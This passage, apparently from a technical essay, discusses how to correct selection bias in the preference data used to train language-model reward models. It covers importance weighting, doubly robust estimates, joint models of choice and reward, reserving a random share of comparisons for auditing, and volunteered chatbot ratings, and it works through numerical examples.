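Ackermann and colleagues also tested an earlier method that weights DPO's loss by the current policy's probability of writing each response, without dividing by the old policy's probability. This weighting is correct only if the old policy wrote every response equally often. In their results, the method did better than ordinary DPO in three of six settings and worse in the other three, although they describe the improvement as consistent. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also applies weights to DPO-style losses.

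Weights have worked better in recommenders. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), leaving them out lowered the new policy's estimated value. The weights still needed a cap, and 0.5 best balanced estimated value with stable training. The value estimates came from logged data, not from tests with live users.

**Weights with other aims.** *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to give each existing comparison a weight w between 0 and 1, based on how well the current policy already agrees with the label. With probability 1 − w, the policy also writes eight new responses to the prompt, and a reward model uses them to make a new pair. The policy then trains on both pairs, with weight w on the old one and 1 − w on the new one.

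With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method gave a win rate of 47.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the learned training weights with 0.5 lowered the win rate to 39.3 percent. The method also needed about 42 percent fewer new labels than standard online training.

But these weights do not correct for selection. A prompt with a w of 0.9 has a 10% chance of entering the training data. An importance weight would multiply its influence by 10, but this method gives its new pair a weight of 0.1. The experiment is good evidence that learned weights can improve a policy, but it does not measure bias relative to any population.

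*Patterning in Practice* (2026) also gives every pair its own weight. It estimates how extra weight on each pair would change the reward model's errors on a benchmark, then solves for the weights that should make the model rely less on surface cues. Because the weights are chosen to produce a kind of behaviour, the weighted data need not represent any population.

A doubly robust estimate combines weights with predicted outcomes instead of relying on weights alone. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) explains that the estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are right. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to preference training and includes tests with random numbers in place of the predicted preferences. The protection is weaker for volunteered ratings, because an unrecorded factor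 that affects both whether people rate and what they prefer can make both the weights and the predictions wrong.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trains the reward model to represent old responses and the current policy's responses in a common form, instead of using weights, and reports that this speeds up policy training. The method needs no new labels, but it assumes that people care about the same features in both sets of responses.

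Engineers can compute the probability that a model generates a response, but they can only estimate the probability that a user rates it. *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) weights users' ratings by the inverse of the probability that a user rates an item.

In a different kind of evaluation, weighting left most of the bias in place. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measured how often a model's written reasoning passed a test, both on all problems and on only those the model answered correctly. It estimated the chance of a correct answer from the number of reasoning steps and weighted each correct case by the inverse of that chance. This closed only 23 percent of the gap between the two pass rates, and a more flexible estimate closed 34 percent. The largest weight in the first version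 was 3.83, so extreme weights were not the problem. The number of steps probably accounted for only part of the selection.

### A joint model of choice and reward

When a program picks pairs using stored scores, a joint model has no hidden link to correct. The reference model may already give higher probabilities to well-liked answers, but engineers know those probabilities. Vedensky and colleagues describe survey models that include some function of the selection weight as a covariate. Engineers could likewise let the reward depend on the logarithm of a response's probability under the reference model. The fit would then show whether people tend to prefer responses the reference model writes more often.

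A joint model could help most with volunteered ratings. In the earlier example, 1,000 users saw an answer and gave it 35 approvals and 60 disapprovals. These two counts are not enough to determine three unknowns: the share of users who were satisfied, the rate at which satisfied users left ratings, and the rate at which dissatisfied users did.

Now suppose 1,000 users see a second answer, which gets 20 approvals and 120 disapprovals. Assume also that satisfied users rate both answers at the same rate, and that dissatisfied users do too. There are now four counts and four unknowns. In the only solution, 5 percent of satisfied users and 20 percent of dissatisfied users leave a rating, and 70 percent of users are satisfied with the first answer and 40 percent with the second.

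This calculation assumes equal rating rates, much as corrections on a map assume smoothness, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If 6 percent of the second answer's satisfied users rate it instead of 5 percent, it gets 24 approvals. The same calculation then puts satisfaction at 76 percent for the first answer and 52 percent for the second.

Engineers could assume that how often people rate answers, and which answers they prefer, change gradually between similar answers. This requires a way to measure the distance between texts. An obvious candidate is the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are usually close together for similar texts. However, people's preferences can change sharply between answers with similar embeddings. For example, an answer that gives the correct medical dose may differ by only a single zero from one that gives ten times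 too much.

Engineers can use a variogram to check how smooth preferences are, because it needs only differences between values, and in a Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of preferring A to B is the difference between their scores. If several people judge each pair, engineers can test whether the squared log-odds, after allowing for noise, rise steadily with embedding distance. In their *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman*, Cressie and Chambers mention a 1990 design by Laslett and McBratney that spreads sites evenly and adds others very close to some of them. The close pairs help show how fast the surface changes, and pairs of near-identical answers could do the same for preferences.

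Yang and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence about whether preferences are smooth. When they gave their weighting network the embedding similarity of the two old responses as an extra input, the win rate rose only from 47.5 to 47.8 percent. The evidence is indirect because this experiment tests only whether similarity helps to set the weights.

Even a good measure of distance might not be enough to identify β, the strength of the link between choice and preference. *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment* explains that collecting more and more readings in a fixed region does not generally reveal a surface's mean or variance. Preference data have an advantage because each prompt provides a new surface, while the town has only one. But pooling prompts helps only if β is similar across them.

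The link may also not be linear. Vedensky and colleagues note that a linear link is wrong when people often sample both high and low values, and some active rules for choosing comparisons do this by pairing a likely winner with a likely loser.

A joint model is therefore better suited to sensitivity analysis than to producing a single corrected answer. With 35 approvals and 60 disapprovals, estimated satisfaction is 37 percent if dissatisfied users are as likely to rate as satisfied ones, 54 percent if twice as likely, and 70 percent if four times as likely.

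### A random share of comparisons

Cressie and Chambers's composite design, which places some sites at random and targets the rest, is easy to copy. Engineers could reserve 5 percent of comparisons for a fixed distribution. They would draw prompts at random from a stored list, have a frozen copy of the starting model write the responses at fixed settings, and assign raters at random. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* calls random allocation across a representative population the gold standard for collecting preferences.

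These comparisons can be used to audit the reward model. If it agrees with 70 percent of the labels on 500 comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 percentage points either way. Engineers can compare this agreement rate with the rate on the current policy's responses. If agreement rises on current responses but falls on the fixed set, training is fitting the reward model to the current policy's responses at the expense of other answers.

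The random share also limits the weights. Suppose 5 percent of pairs come from the fixed distribution and 95 percent from the current policy. To make all the data represent the fixed distribution, the weight for a pair is

fixed probability / (0.05 × fixed probability + 0.95 × current probability).

The weight can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20, however far the policy moves. With 10,000 comparisons, the effective sample size is therefore at least about 500, the number that engineers drew at random. Ackermann and colleagues' mixture also limited the weights, but it introduced some bias because their data came only from the old policy. Here the mixture describes how engineers actually collected the data.

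Engineers should not audit a reward model on comparisons that it trained on, so they have to divide the random share between training and auditing. A small share also contains few rare requests. If 1 percent of prompts concern medicine, 500 random comparisons will include about 5 on medicine. Engineers can solve this by drawing a set number of comparisons from each topic, as long as they record the numbers and weight the topics back to their true proportions.

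A random share is the most dependable correction for preference data because it requires the fewest assumptions. This judgement is based on survey practice and the arithmetic above, not on trials in live preference training. The best size for the share depends on how much engineers distrust the reward model, which no formula can determine in advance.

### Volunteered ratings

The company that runs a chatbot can record every time it shows a user the rating buttons, whether or not the user presses one. Unrated answers are then equivalent to recorded absences in ecology. How often a user rates answers can indicate their effort, just as a birdwatcher's records of other species indicate theirs.

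Post-stratification can then correct for differences between groups. Suppose programmers are 20 percent of users but give 60 percent of the ratings. They approve of 50 percent of the answers they rate, and other users approve of 80 percent. The raw approval rate is 62 percent, and weighting the groups by their true sizes raises it to 74 percent. But if dissatisfied users in both groups are four times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the true rate is about 91 percent, so the weighting removes less than half of the error.

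Some groups may be too small to give a reliable average. Vedensky and colleagues describe combining post-stratification with a multilevel model, which shares information between groups and can even produce estimates for groups with no ratings. The method still needs the true size of every group, which outsiders usually don't know. *Constraining Participation* (2024) notes that the number and characteristics of ChatGPT's users, and of those who submit feedback, are not freely available.

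Showing users randomly chosen answers would not solve the problem, because users would still decide whether to rate them. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) makes the same point about recommenders. The company would have to ask a random sample of users for their opinions and follow up with those who did not reply. If some still did not reply, the company could only calculate a range of possible approval rates, as with the applicants who received no loan.

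Having a language model fill in the missing ratings instead would probably leave out much of what makes users' opinions worth collecting. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models fixed 9 to 32 percent more faulty answers when they had users' feedback, but models acting as judges often failed to prefer the improved versions. The judges did worst on problems that a model had been unable to fix without feedback.

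### Where the comparison with maps breaks down

The town's boundary stays the same while the council takes samples, but a policy changes in every round, and so do the responses that matter most. Weights chosen to represent the current policy are out of date after the next update, which is why Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model between rounds. A fixed audit set avoids this problem by keeping the population constant, but its responses gradually become less like those that users see.

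Area also gives a map a natural measure. If sites were spread evenly, a district with a tenth of the land would have about a tenth of the sites, so an analyst can recognise an empty district as unusual. Text has no comparable measure. Counting every string equally would be useless because nearly all strings are gibberish, and long ones vastly outnumber short ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ times as many strings of 200 tokens as of 100. Engineers therefore have to choose a reference distribution, and the weights depend on that choice. They also have to decide whether ten wordings of the same answer count once or ten times.

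The amount of lead in a garden has one true value, even if measurements of it contain errors, but two people can sincerely disagree about which answer is better. The target population must therefore include people as well as prompts and responses. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) reports that 20 people supplied 80 percent of the feedback in a 2022 data set by Bai and colleagues, and that 5 people supplied half of the feedback in a 2021 data set by Nakano and colleagues.

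The effective sample size formula also works here, with each person's number of labels as the weight. It gives at most about 31 people for the 2022 data and at most 20 for the 2021 data, no matter how many labels they produced. These are the relevant figures when most of the disagreement is between people. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* recommends attaching a pseudonymous identifier to every label, which would let engineers calculate the effective sample size and limit any one person's influence.

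Finally, using a chatbot may change what people like, whereas testing soil does not change how much lead it contains. Users who read one style of answer every day might come to prefer it, or grow tired of it. If approval of that style rises between rounds, engineers cannot tell from the ratings whether the sample changed or the users' preferences did. Asking the same questions of a group that does not use the system could help distinguish the two. Corrections for selection cannot do this by themselves, because they assume the quantity being measured stays the same.

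### Whether flexible reward models make correction unnecessary

All this may matter only for models that are too simple, like the straight line through the lead readings. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the reward model can represent people's choice probabilities, unlimited data recover those probabilities for every pair that people compare. The active learning experiments with neural networks also support this view, since weighting did not improve predictions.

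The reply is reasonable when programs choose the pairs, every important kind of answer appears often, and a single score per answer can describe people's choices. Weighting may then add variance for little benefit. But Pukdee and colleagues' guarantee covers only pairs that people compare. A larger network also cannot remove the misfit in the example of the joke and the two serious answers. Gopalan and colleagues consider misspecification typical for DPO.

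Flexible models can also learn the wrong reward from data with limited overlap. In another experiment in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, the true reward depended on how truthful a response was and how well it followed instructions. When these two qualities were uncorrelated in training, accuracy was 69.3 percent on data similar to the training data and 64.5 percent on data where they were negatively correlated. When their correlation in training was 0.9, accuracy fell to 67.6 percent on similar data and 57.8 percent on the negatively correlated data, so testing only on similar data would barely reveal the problem. The correlation between the two qualities in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

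*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models can turn weak associations in human choices, such as a slight preference for a style of writing, into much stronger preferences. Using a more flexible reward model does not prevent this and may make it easier.

A more flexible model does not help when the labels are a biased sample. A larger reward model trained on the volunteered ratings would only fit the 37 percent approval rate more closely.
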